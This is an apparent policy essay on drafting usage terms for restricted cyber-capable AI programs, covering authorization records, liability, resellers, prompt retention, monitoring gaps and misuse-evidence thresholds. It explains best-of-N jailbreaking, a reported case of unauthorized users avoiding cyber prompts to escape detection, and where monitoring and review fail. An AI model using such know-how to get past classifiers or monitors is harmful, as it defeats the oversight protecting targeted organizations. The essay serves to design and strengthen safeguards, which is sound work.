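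An exception follows for authorized testing and similar work, provided that it doesn't "enable real-world harm". That condition greatly narrows the exception, because a working exploit enables harm if somebody steals it. A cautious lawyer could tell an honest red team that the exception doesn't cover developing exploits, which is what the team most needs the model for.

The definition on OpenAI's current Daybreak page is shorter and better. OpenAI now defines cyber abuse as compromising a system's integrity, confidentiality or availability, which roughly means altering its data, exposing its data or making the system unusable. The definition includes dual-use activity carried out with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or "in excess of granted authorization". The last phrase covers a tester who is hired to examine a company's website but moves on to its email server. The August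 definition covered that tester only indirectly. But OpenAI still doesn't explain what makes an authorization proper, and no reviewer can see malicious intent.

There is also some doubt about which definition applies. A customer that signed in August has the older one in its contract, and OpenAI doesn't explain on the help page how the two fit together. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November, have sections on synthetic voices and credit scores but none on Daybreak. Many of the program's rules are therefore on help pages, which a company can edit at any time. Each version of a rule should have a number and a date, and customers should get notice before a stricter version binds them.

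Bans that hold in every tier are easier to enforce because nobody has to determine whether the user was authorized. Anthropic's list, which includes denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, mostly works this way. But the company's general policy exempts authorized testing from its section on computer intrusion, which also covers denial-of-service attacks. A bank that wants to know whether its website would survive a flood of traffic may therefore test it under the general policy but not under the access program. Both documents apply to program members, so the stricter rule presumably applies. A clause stating which document prevails would settle the question.

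### Credentials, discretion and liability

The addendum's fourth clause covers credentials, meaning the organization's ID, its API keys and the individual user IDs that OpenAI approved. The customer may give access only to staff with a valid need, and may not pass the credentials or the model's capabilities to third parties without written consent. The customer is also responsible for everything anyone does with the credentials, so it cannot excuse misuse by blaming a rogue employee or a thief.

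The clause's ban on sharing covers third parties but not colleagues within the company. An engineer at the hospital-software firm could borrow a colleague's login without breaking any express rule in the clause, provided both had a valid need for access, but Halden's records would attribute the engineer's activity to the colleague. Adding a sentence that assigns each login to one named person and bars anyone else from using it would fix this.

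Customers must also notify OpenAI "immediately" if they know of or reasonably suspect unauthorized use. Reasonable suspicion is the right trigger, since a customer that waits for certainty may wait for weeks, but people disagree about what "immediately" means. Anthropic's *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, a contract for companies that promote Claude and sell services around it, gives partners 72 hours to report a security incident affecting Anthropic's confidential information, but that period starts only once they have confirmed the incident. A drafter can combine the two terms by requiring notice within 72 hours of reasonable suspicion.

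In the fifth clause, OpenAI reserves the right to take any action it thinks necessary, in its sole discretion, including suspension without a refund. This power is reasonable in itself, because a developer shouldn't have to win an argument about contract law before cutting off someone who is using a model to attack a hospital. But OpenAI doesn't promise to act, give reasons or apply any standard of evidence. Anthropic has a little less discretion. It reserves the right to withdraw program access if it sees activity that violates its policies, although under its general policy a suspected violation is enough for a suspension.

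In this respect, the contracts have changed less since the early policies than one might hope. Klyman reported that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. Neither the addendum nor Anthropic's program guide entitles a suspended user to an explanation. Anthropic has made one helpful concession by stating in its policy that a blocked request doesn't by itself indicate a violation. Vetted testers need that assurance in writing because they often trigger the classifiers.

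The sixth clause requires the customer to indemnify OpenAI, meaning cover its costs, if a third party makes a claim over use of the credentials that breaks the addendum. OpenAI also removes the main contract's limits on the customer's liability. Suppose the engineer's scan crashes the competitor's product, the competitor recovers $3 million from Halden, and Halden's ordinary contract caps the customer's liability at $200,000. Halden would bear $2.8 million of the loss under the cap, but without it the hospital-software firm owes the full $3 million. That gives the firm's managers a strong reason to watch what their engineers do.

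Uncapped liability works only on customers that have something to lose. A two-person testing firm can't pay $3 million, and the liability may scare away careful small firms more than reckless ones, which don't read contracts closely. It may also discourage reporting. The indemnity covers any use of the credentials in breach of the terms, apparently including use by a thief, so a customer that discovers a stolen key must promptly give OpenAI evidence that could bankrupt the customer. A drafter could keep liability uncapped for deliberate misuse and concealment, but restore the cap for a customer that met its security duties and reported the theft on time. The developer would bear more of the cost of some thefts, but it would hear about them sooner.

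### Extra terms for government work

Government users accept three more terms. Their work must support a government mission that OpenAI has approved, a government environment, or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. They may not use the model for offensive operations. Contractors may not use the government's access for their own corporate security or to develop commercial products. This last restriction is probably the most useful, because a defense contractor's engineers often work on both government and company projects.

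The terms leave unclear where defense ends. An agency that breaks into a criminal group's server to switch it off could describe the operation as protecting its own networks. The ban on unauthorized access may not rule this out, because a government can pass a law authorizing itself. OpenAI also exempts government bodies from the indemnity if the law prohibits them from agreeing to it, so the sixth clause may put no financial pressure on these customers.

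OpenAI adds restrictions for government users, while Anthropic reserves the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor its restrictions to their mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Klyman warned about such private arrangements in 2024. The customer knows what its contract allows, but regulators and the public may believe that the published policy applies to everyone. A developer could at least publish how many exceptions it has made and which rule each one changes.

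### Working for customers

Usage terms can limit both whose systems a user tests and for whom the user tests them. OpenAI's Daybreak page allows testing of systems that a customer owns, operates or has explicit authorization to test, which seems to cover a penetration testing firm with a signed client contract. But OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for administrators, restricts access to internal work and excludes security services that a customer sells to others. The firm therefore can't use its ordinary access on a paying client's network, even with the client's consent.

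It has to apply to OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber partner program instead. Partners can build approved capabilities into a product with limited workflows and curated results, or they can run a managed service in which their own trained staff operate the model and give the client the outcome.

Anthropic makes the same distinction and explains in more detail how to get approval for customer-facing use. Every approved tier covers internal use, but an organization needs a separate approval for each service or product it offers to customers. If a firm runs the model for clients, its staff must review everything the clients receive. A constrained defensive product must have data retention on, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products whose users can prompt the model freely. The applicant describes how the service works and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic aims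 to answer in about a week.

Resale matters so much because it bypasses the vetting. If each of Halden's 200 members served 50 clients, Lantern would reach 10,000 organizations that Halden had never examined. Approving each service separately, rather than approving the firm once, limits this. Even a reputable firm with permission to deliver written test reports might later add a chat window, which would let clients Halden had never examined give Lantern instructions directly.

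Anyone registering a service with Anthropic must also accept its Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. The company names the addendum in its program guide but doesn't describe its contents, so a firm can't learn from the guide what obligations it would take on. A partner logo also doesn't show clients that a company may use, resell or sublicense Anthropic's services, because acceptance into the network gives it no such right under the Claude Partner Network Agreement.

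Cloud platforms add another contract. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on 27 May 2026, applies to models that Google designates as Advanced AI, including all versions of Claude Mythos and several OpenAI models. The customer agrees that Google may keep prompts and outputs for up to 60 days and have staff review them for violations. A reseller must put equivalent duties into its customer's contract and give Google the right to enforce them directly.

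A restricted access program could use that last provision. Suppose the hospital-software firm buys Lantern through a reseller and has never signed anything with Halden. Halden could then enforce the rules against the firm directly, without first persuading the reseller to act. The duties in Google's addendum mainly cover storing and reviewing data, so Halden would also need to pass down the limits on use, including the approved use and the ban on further resale.

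These terms all control access to the model much more tightly than they control its output. Under a 2025 copy of its main services agreement, OpenAI assigns ownership of the output to the customer. A red team that writes 40 exploits and then leaves Daybreak therefore still owns them, and the addendum doesn't require it to store them safely or delete them. The rules on abuse would forbid using the exploits in an attack, but they wouldn't help much if a departing employee copied the folder. A program that permits exploit development should require customers to encrypt working exploits, record who holds them and delete them by a fixed date after the test. But it shouldn't stop people from warning others. Anthropic had to revise its earlier position on this in May, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026).

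### Proving that a test is authorized

Nearly every rule above depends on the word "authorized", and neither company defines it well enough for an outsider to check whether a use qualifies. Anthropic comes closest by requiring red teams to confirm that their tests are approved in advance. But a team confirms this when it applies for access, before most of the tests exist, so the confirmation shows only that the team claims to have a sensible procedure, not that anyone agreed to a particular later test.

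A checkable definition needs a written record for each test. Suppose the hospital-software firm and its competitor exchange appointment data, and the competitor agrees to let the firm test the connection. Their record might look like this:

| Item | What the record contains | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Named systems | The competitor's appointment service, version 4.2, on two test servers listed by network address | Compare the addresses with those in the testers' logs |
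| Owner's written consent | The signature of the competitor's head of security, with a statement of authority over both servers | Call the competitor on a number from an independent source |
| Dates | 09:00 on 1 February to 17:00 on 12 February 2027 | Compare them with the times of the requests |
| Limits | Invented patient data only; no denial of service; no access to other systems | Read the commands that the testers ran |
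| Stop contact | A named person at each company who answers the phone throughout; testing stops within 15 minutes of a call | Call the number, and compare the time of any stop order with the last command |

The owner's consent is the easiest item to fake, since anybody can type a letter and sign it. A stronger check is to have the supposed owner put a one-time code on the server, which only someone who controls the machine can do. Anthropic already does something similar for another purpose, requiring customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider to run a command that proves they administer the account. The code doesn't prove authority, however, because a junior administrator can place it without having any right to approve an attack. The signature and the code together are therefore stronger evidence than either alone.

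Anthropic's exemption covers systems that a user owns or operates, but the operator may not be the owner. A hospital may operate a scanner that belongs to the manufacturer, and a company may run its website on rented servers. The operator can then consent only to what its contract allows it to permit. The record should state whether anyone else's consent is necessary and, if so, include that consent.

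The developer can't check all of this from its own data. If a tester asks Lantern for an exploit and then runs it from a separate laptop, Halden will see the request but not the target. Technical controls can miss this too. OpenAI requires an allowlist of network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber by default, but that limits where requests to the model come from, not which systems a user attacks with the answers. So the testers have to keep their own logs, and someone else should be able to read them.

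A firm could also write the record after a complaint arrives and backdate it. Halden can easily prevent this by asking for a hash of the record before the test begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Halden would learn nothing about the competitor's servers from the hash, but could use it to confirm that a record the firm produced later was the original.

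Some legitimate work doesn't fit this form. A company that runs a bug bounty gives permission to testers whose names it doesn't know, so the record there should be a dated copy of the bounty's published scope. Incident responders may have to act within minutes of finding an intruder, and waiting for a signed form before touching a compromised machine would give the intruder more time. For them, a recorded phone call should be enough if written consent follows within 24 hours.

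### A vague clause rewritten

Suppose Halden's first draft read: "Customers may use Lantern only for legitimate and authorized security work." The engineer who scanned the competitor's product could argue that the scan was legitimate because it might protect patients, and that a manager had authorized it. Both claims might be true, and Halden would then have to argue about motives and whose authorization counts.

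The engineer may have scanned the competitor's live service, or a copy of its software that the firm had installed on its own machine. If it was a copy, the firm operates the system, and Anthropic's exemption might well cover the scan. Anthropic also counts independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure (telling a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it) as internal use, as long as the researcher follows the program's rules. This is sensible for independent researchers, who find many important flaws in other people's software, but Halden may not want to extend it to a firm that asked only to scan its own code.

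A checkable version has to deal with both cases:

> A customer may direct Lantern at a system only if (a) the customer owns the system, including the software under test, and runs it on its own equipment; (b) the customer holds an authorization record that a person with authority over the system signed before the test; or (c) the system is a copy of someone else's software on an isolated machine that the customer controls, and Halden's approval letter permits independent research. A record under (b) must name the systems, the start and end times, the limits and a stop contact, and the customer must send Halden a hash of it before the first request. The customer must keep its records and test logs for two years and give Halden copies within two business days of a request. Work that meets none of these conditions is unauthorized, whatever its purpose. If the customer can't produce a record,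 Halden will treat the test as unauthorized.

Halden can apply the new clause to the engineer's case without asking about motives. If the target was the live service, Halden asks for the record, and there isn't one. If it was an installed copy, Halden checks the approval letter, which mentions only the firm's own code. Either way, the firm is in breach, and the consequence schedule determines what follows.

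The last sentence of the clause puts the burden of proof on the customer. That is harsh on a firm that obtained consent and then lost the file. But the firm is the only party that could have kept the file, and otherwise Halden would have to prove that no owner anywhere gave permission, which it could hardly ever do.

Complying with the clause takes honest users some time. If each record takes 20 minutes to fill in, a member that runs 30 tests a year on other people's systems will spend ten hours a year on paperwork. A professional testing firm will have less extra work because it already agrees most of these details with its client. A company that only scans its own code has no records to fill in.

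### Clauses to add

A drafter who starts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms would still need to write the following clauses, because the companies omit them, leave them vague or keep the decision for themselves:

- A definition of authorization that specifies the record a customer must hold for each test and how long it must keep it.
- A statement of the approved use in the approval letter, with an end date and a rule that new kinds of work need consent first. OpenAI's addendum requires only notice.
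- A list of the changes that a customer must report, with a number of days for each.
- A rule that each login belongs to one person, which OpenAI's credentials clause lacks.
- A deadline in hours for reporting suspected misuse, and a cap on liability for customers that meet it.
- Storage and deletion rules for exploits and other dangerous output, which continue to apply after access ends.
- A duty on resellers to pass down the limits on use, with a right for the developer to enforce them directly.
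- An order of precedence for the main contract, the general policy, the program terms and the help pages, with notice before any of them becomes stricter.
- A commitment by the developer to respond to evidence of misuse, give the user reasons and hear an appeal.

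## Dividing the work of monitoring, record-keeping and reporting

A developer that promises to respond to evidence of misuse needs someone to record it and pass it on, and usually no single company holds all of it. Suppose the engineer at the hospital-software firm sends Lantern a request from a work laptop. The firm bought its access through a cloud provider, which rents out computing power and offers other companies' models on its platform. The request crosses the firm's network, passes through the firm's account with the cloud provider and reaches Lantern, where Halden's classifiers check it.

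The firm knows the most about the context of a request: which project the engineer was working on, which laptop sent the request and, if the firm logs outgoing traffic, which systems the engineer contacted afterwards. Halden can't see any of that. But the firm can monitor only its own staff, and it may prefer not to find out what they did.

The cloud provider has the account, the time, the network address and the bill, and on some platforms it also stores the prompts and answers. It doesn't normally have the application form, so it can't tell whether a request for an exploit fits the approved use.

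Halden has the form and the classifier results, and only it can compare customers. If an attacker split a job among stolen accounts at five firms, each firm might see only a few unremarkable requests. Halden could connect them, provided it could search all five sets of records.

### Thirty days of prompts

The retention rule in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* took effect on 9 June 2026. Prompts and answers are kept for 30 days on every platform. The rule covers both the public Fable models and the Mythos models. It mainly affected businesses with zero data retention, because Anthropic already stored consumers' conversations.

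Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of one prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each version had a 1% chance of beating the classifier, independently of the others, at least one of 300 versions would succeed about 95% of the time. A system that judged each request and then discarded it would block about 297 of the 300 but keep no record linking them.

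By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Each time they do, the system records it in a log they can't alter. After 30 days, Anthropic's systems delete the data, unless a flag or a legal duty requires the company to keep it.

Thirty days is long enough to spot a pattern but short for an investigation. If the competitor found traces of the engineer's scan six weeks later, Halden would already have deleted the prompts unless its classifier had flagged them. Keeping every prompt for a year would solve this but greatly reduce users' privacy. A less intrusive solution is to delete the text after 30 days but keep the account name, time, model and classifier result for two years. Halden could then confirm that the engineer was using Lantern at the time of the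 scan and ask the firm for its own test logs. It should also suspend deletion for any account named in a credible complaint.

Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Organizations with this exemption can also use all the models in the Cyber Verification Program without retention for internal work. The exemption is meant to last until Anthropic finishes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud.

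The exemption is hard to defend for offensive work. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw it in response to misuse, but is less likely to discover misuse when it keeps no prompts. Its real-time classifiers still check the traffic, but the program relaxes these safeguards. Exempt organizations may well be among the most carefully supervised, since many are in regulated industries. Even so, Halden would do better to offer such an exemption only for defensive tasks.

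### When an intermediary can't pass on a flag

A cloud provider can interrupt the process of monitoring, record-keeping and reporting. One example is Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several developers. When a customer uses a Mythos-class model there, the retained data stays with Amazon. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags in the Cyber Verification Program by default, but Bedrock doesn't yet support this review.

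Without that review, if a classifier flagged a request for ransomware code, no person could read the conversation to see whether the user was an extortionist or an analyst describing an old attack. The developer would have to either suspend every flagged user or ignore the flags.

Anthropic therefore closes the program to ordinary Bedrock customers. Organizations with a retention exemption can still join through Bedrock, because the review requirement doesn't apply to them. On Bedrock, the program thus perversely excludes customers willing to let Anthropic review their flags while admitting those that have arranged for nobody to keep their prompts. Anthropic says it is working to open the program to all Bedrock customers.

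Google's platform has a working route for sharing data with Anthropic, but it depends on the customer's administrator. Anthropic explains that the administrator has to link each project, accept Google's safety addendum, and turn on data sharing for each model and region in use. A firm with three projects, two models and two regions would have 12 settings to get right. A developer should arrange such steps so that missing one blocks access to the model, because if it only switches off the monitoring, nobody will complain or notice.

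Resellers add another gap when they offer models from several developers under different data retention rules. According to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*, the coding tool turns off its Privacy Mode for requests to Claude models with relaxed cyber safeguards, because Anthropic doesn't allow zero data retention for those requests. Other models in the same conversation keep the customer's usual privacy settings. A user could plan an attack with one model and write the exploit with another, and a reviewer might find only part of the conversation.

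The contract can also depend on how the customer buys access. A customer that reaches OpenAI's cyber program through Bedrock has a different main agreement from one that buys directly. Halden should check that the duties to keep records and pass on flags appear in whichever agreement the customer signs, and it shouldn't sell through a platform that can't perform them.

### Securing the customer's end

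Much of the customer's work is making sure that only the person named on an account uses it. If someone else uses it, the records will log the account's activity accurately but attribute it to the wrong person.

Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant login for its upper tiers, because ordinary two-step codes can be stolen. When an employee types a password and a code into a fake login page, the attacker can pass both to the real site within seconds. A physical security key or a passkey prevents this by tying its response to the site's address, so a fake page cannot collect a response that works on the real site.

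Anyone who copies an API key can use it. If a company replaces its keys every week, a key stolen at a random moment would still work for three and a half days on average. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes an alternative in which a company's software identifies itself through the company's own identity system and receives a short-lived credential with limited permissions. If that credential lasted an hour, a thief could use it for half an hour on average.

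Anthropic's guide is inconsistent about API keys. It asks applicants for Red Team Access to attest that they replace their keys at least every seven days, but its setup instructions require keys to be turned off for that tier. A firm could attest truthfully and then find that its workspace won't start. Turning keys off is the better rule, and the attestation should match it.

The upper tiers also require devices that the employer controls and accounts on its email domain that it can close when somebody leaves. Specialized Access adds malware protection and single sign-on, which lets the employer cut off a person's access to everything at once. Background checks are weaker evidence because they may reveal a past fraud conviction but not a recent grudge.

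Limits on outgoing network traffic deserve more attention than they get. They can stop a tester, or an AI agent working for one, from reaching systems outside the agreed test. They can also log the systems the tester did reach, which Halden can't see for itself. Anthropic asks for these limits, and a drafter should ask for the logs too.

When something goes wrong, the customer has to tell the developer within 72 hours of reasonably suspecting it. The customer can meet that deadline only if its employees know whom to call, so it should name one security contact. It should also accept reports about a manager as readily as reports about a junior engineer.

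### The Mythos Preview case of April 2026

These duties are designed for intruders who come through a customer, but in the best-known case so far, the intruders reportedly came through one of the developer's own suppliers.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that purpose. The group guessed the new model's online address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. It had learned the format from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train their models.

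If this account is right, a login issued for some models also worked for a model its holder had no permission to use, and the only other obstacle was an address that outsiders could guess. Anthropic hasn't publicly confirmed the details.

Prompt monitoring would have been unlikely to catch the group. According to the extract from Bloomberg's story that Slashdot carried under the same title, its members avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites instead, partly to escape detection. The case came to light because somebody talked to reporters. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the source backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that its own systems hadn't found the group first.

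The company added that it had no indication of activity outside the vendor's environment or of any effect on its own systems. The group still had access when the story appeared, and the source said it could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the outcome of its investigation. In June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for that month's export controls. No public evidence connects that group to the forum.

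*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, security chief of Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His warning about large programs is fair, but the reported route went through a contractor, so Anthropic could have halved the number of approved companies and still left that route open.

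A much simpler check might have worked. Every night, Halden could compare the accounts that had sent Lantern requests with the list of approved accounts. Any account not on the list is a breach, whatever its user asked for, so the check needs no classifier and nobody has to read prompts. It wouldn't catch a thief using an approved account. Halden would need other signs for that, such as a login from an unfamiliar device. But it would have a good chance of finding an intruder using an unapproved account within a day, whereas Mythos Preview's uninvited users had two weeks before the story appeared.

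Suppliers also need their own terms. Halden should give a contractor's staff access only to named models, end that access when the job ends, and require the contractor to report misuse as quickly as a customer must.

### Privacy objections and the designs offered in reply

Customers have good reasons to dislike this record-keeping. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found its models difficult to use if their data was retained. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers and change their contracts. Some rules also restrict who may see particular material, such as privileged legal advice or reports on drug safety. Anthropic expected the retention rule to be "unpopular" with customers used to zero retention, according to a company risk report quoted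 in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

The trade-secret objection is especially strong in cybersecurity. A month of Lantern's prompts and answers would include the source code of 200 organizations and a list of flaws they hadn't yet fixed. An attacker who stole these records wouldn't need Lantern to find the flaws. Strict rules for Halden's reviewers would reduce the risk of an insider reading the records, but Halden would still hold all the records in one place.

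Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets the customer keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any flag to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to look at the content. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though the cloud provider bills for storage. The company developed it with more than 100 customers, including large banks, and planned to make it broadly available in the fall, but it was still not generally available at the start of December.

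As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Reviewing the program's 100 or so false flags a day, at 20 minutes each, would take four or five full-time reviewers at Halden. Most customers could manage to review their own. A security firm with 2,000 users would get about ten false flags a day, or a little over three hours of work, and an open-source project with three users would get one roughly every two months.

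Misuse is harder to catch when the customer is the wrongdoer. If the engineer's manager ordered the scan of the competitor's product and also handles the firm's alerts, the flag will not reach anyone else. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy. The design will probably work well against thieves and rogue employees, whom the customer also wants to catch, but badly against a dishonest firm.

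OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an alternative, Private Safety Processing, that gives the developer a little more information. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests, while the content stays in storage the customer controls or under keys only the customer holds. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. The customer can share the content if it wants to appeal.

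That signal is useful when it doesn't fit the customer's approved use. If a firm that only scans its own code triggers a severe malware alert, OpenAI should call the firm. The same alert from a red team may mean that the team is doing its job, and OpenAI can't tell without seeing the content. The misuse thresholds should determine how much weight such a signal gets.

OpenAI also has a fallback called Safety Retention, which lets it end a particular customer's zero retention for certain models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. Its staff may then read the content that classifiers flag. OpenAI promises the customer written notice before making this change. Advance notice is fair to an honest firm with one bad employee, but it also gives a guilty firm time to stop the misuse before retention begins. In urgent cases, the developer should be able to start retention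 at once and give notice within a few days.

Halden could combine the two designs. The customer would store the content and review each flag, while Halden would receive the flag's category and severity and a short written finding from the customer. The storage would have to prevent anyone from deleting or editing records for 30 days, since a customer that controls its own logs could otherwise remove records that reflect badly on it. Scanning each customer's records separately would still miss the attacker who uses accounts at five firms. To catch that attacker, the scanners would have to share some information between customers, perhaps hashes of suspicious files, and customers would have to agree to this in the contract.

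### Duties by party

Halden's contracts could divide the work as follows. The periods are suggestions, and the customer's row assumes that it stores its own prompts.

| Party | What it can see | What it should keep | What it should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The purpose of the request and the use of the answer | The authorization record for each test | Suspected misuse, a stolen login or a lost device, to the firm's security contact the same day |
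| Customer | Its staff, devices, outgoing traffic and full alerts | Prompts and answers for 30 days; authorization records, test logs and traffic logs for two years | Suspected misuse, to Halden within 72 hours; a finding on each flag within five business days; any damage, to the owner of the affected system |
| Cloud provider or reseller | Accounts, times and network addresses; on some platforms, prompts and answers | Account records for two years; any prompts it stores for 30 days | Flags, to Halden within an hour; any failure of logging or review, within 24 hours |
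| Halden | Applications, classifier results and patterns across customers; content, if it stores it | Any prompts it stores for 30 days, or longer after a flag or complaint; account records for two years; a tamper-proof log of every human review | Flags and signs of stolen credentials, to the customer within 24 hours; damage that the customer fails to report, to the affected owner; whatever the law requires, to the authorities |
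| Halden's suppliers | The models they test or host, and their own staff's use of them | A list of who may use each model, with login records for two years | Any shared login or use by an unlisted person, to Halden within 72 hours |

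## Setting thresholds for suspected and confirmed misuse

Anyone who can act on a flag needs to know how much evidence each response requires. Halden's classifiers will produce about 3,000 false flags a month. If Halden suspended every flagged user, it would soon lose most of its customers, but an attacker could do a lot of damage while Halden waited for certainty. Its thresholds therefore have to allow some responses on weak evidence and reserve others for strong evidence.

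### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 20 of Halden's 20,000 users are malicious. Besides flagging single requests, Halden runs a classifier that looks at each user's activity over a month and flags accounts that seem dangerous. It catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 18 malicious users and about 200 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flags are right.

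Most flags fall on honest users because the base rate, the share of users who are malicious, is one in 1,000 in this example. A small error rate among 19,980 honest users produces far more flags than 20 malicious users can. Better vetting lowers the base rate, which makes each flag less reliable. If vetting left only two malicious users and the classifier stayed the same, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

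A second review helps a great deal. Suppose a reviewer examines all 218 flagged accounts, recognizes 95% of the malicious users and wrongly confirms 2% of the honest ones. The reviewer would confirm about 17 malicious users and four honest ones, so about 19% of the confirmed users would be innocent, which is still too many for a permanent ban. Three of the 20 malicious users would be missed.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. That is unlikely if both look at the same prompt, because wording that misled the classifier may mislead the reviewer too. If the reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of the flagged honest users instead of 2%, 40 honest users would be confirmed as misusers, and only 30% of the confirmed cases would be actual misuse.

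Halden can make the review more independent by giving the reviewer evidence that the classifier didn't have, such as the authorization record, the customer's test logs or a call to its security contact. The reviewer should also write down a judgment before seeing the classifier's score. A second AI model that reads the same text is cheap to add but may well make the same mistakes as the classifier.

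In practice, Halden won't know its error rates at the start. Checking flagged accounts will show how many flags are false, but finding out how many malicious users the classifier misses is much harder. In this example, it misses two among almost 19,800 unflagged accounts, and a random sample of 500 would have only about a one in 20 chance of including either. Halden would learn more by having its own staff imitate misuse from test accounts and counting how often the classifier flags them.

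### An evidence ladder

Halden's thresholds could use five levels of evidence. The numbers are suggestions, and each period starts when the evidence reaches the person who decides.

| Level | Evidence required | Who decides | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single flag | An automated signal about one request or account | A trained reviewer at the customer, or at Halden if Halden stores the content | Five business days; one hour for the gravest categories, with Halden's on-call safety officer |
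| Pattern of flags | Three or more flags in 30 days that share a target or method and that the approved use doesn't explain, or linked flags at several customers | A Halden investigator | Two business days |
| Activity outside the approved use | Requests, logs or a complaint pointing to work that the approval letter doesn't cover | The investigator, after asking the customer for its authorization record | Three business days, of which the customer has two to answer |
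| Confirmed breach | Evidence from two separate sources that a particular account broke a particular clause, plus the customer's answer or its failure to give one | A second investigator who is new to the case, with a manager from outside sales | Ten business days |
| Harm in progress | Specific signs that somebody is damaging a system, stealing data or endangering people, or is about to | The on-call safety officer, alone | One hour, day or night |

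Repeated flags can be weaker evidence of misuse than they seem. A red team that writes exploits all week may trigger the same classifier 40 times for the same innocent reason, and the later flags add almost no evidence to the first. Investigators should therefore count only flags that the approved use doesn't explain.

A case doesn't have to pass through every level. When the engineer at the hospital-software firm points Lantern at the competitor's product, a single flag may be enough to send the case to an investigator, because the firm's approval letter covers only its own code. The investigator asks for the authorization record, and the firm has none. If the firm's traffic logs also show connections to the competitor's servers, a second investigator can confirm the breach. If the scan had begun to crash a service that hospitals were using, the on-call officer could have acted within the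 hour, without waiting for confirmation.

Harm in progress comes last in the table because it is the most urgent level, even though the evidence for it may be weaker than for a confirmed breach. An officer who acts alone on weak evidence should hand the case to an investigator the next morning, so that someone else checks the decision.

### What detected misuse has looked like

Developers' reports on the misuse they have caught help show whether these deadlines are realistic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included suspected state spies, extortion gangs and a lone hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause). Many had automated much of their work, with AI agents running in parallel and saved notes that let a campaign resume the next day. One espionage operation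 targeted more than 20 organizations, and another, whose members included two Chinese university students, targeted about 50. A reviewer who saw one request at a time could easily have missed the scale of either operation.

The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and members of an extortion group used another stolen key for about three weeks. Single break-ins were much faster. One intruder went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Taking ten business days to confirm a breach would be tolerable for a campaign that lasts months but far too slow to stop a break-in like that, so the on-call officer needs the power to act before a breach is confirmed.

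Stolen keys also make it harder to tell who broke the rules. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners, so the misuse would have appeared in a developer's records under honest customers' accounts. Before Halden treats a customer as the wrongdoer, it should check whether the device, location and hours of use match those of the customer's staff.

Real credentials don't rule out misuse either. According to Anthropic, one attacker claimed to have collected bug bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies it had also broken into and extorted. If so, the attacker could have shown a reviewer genuine proof of legitimate security work for its own victims. Reviewers should therefore treat an authorization record as covering only the test it describes.

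Much of the best evidence came from outside the developers' systems. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of phishing, the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Another OpenAI *Cyber Operation* case study (2025) linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because the criminals had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. This evidence doesn't depend on how a classifier labels a prompt, so it can provide the independent confirmation that the arithmetic shows is needed.

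A developer may also see only a harmless-looking part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers seldom stay on one platform and may use different AI models for different steps. Halden should therefore publish an address for outside complaints and investigate credible ones even if its own classifiers have flagged nothing.

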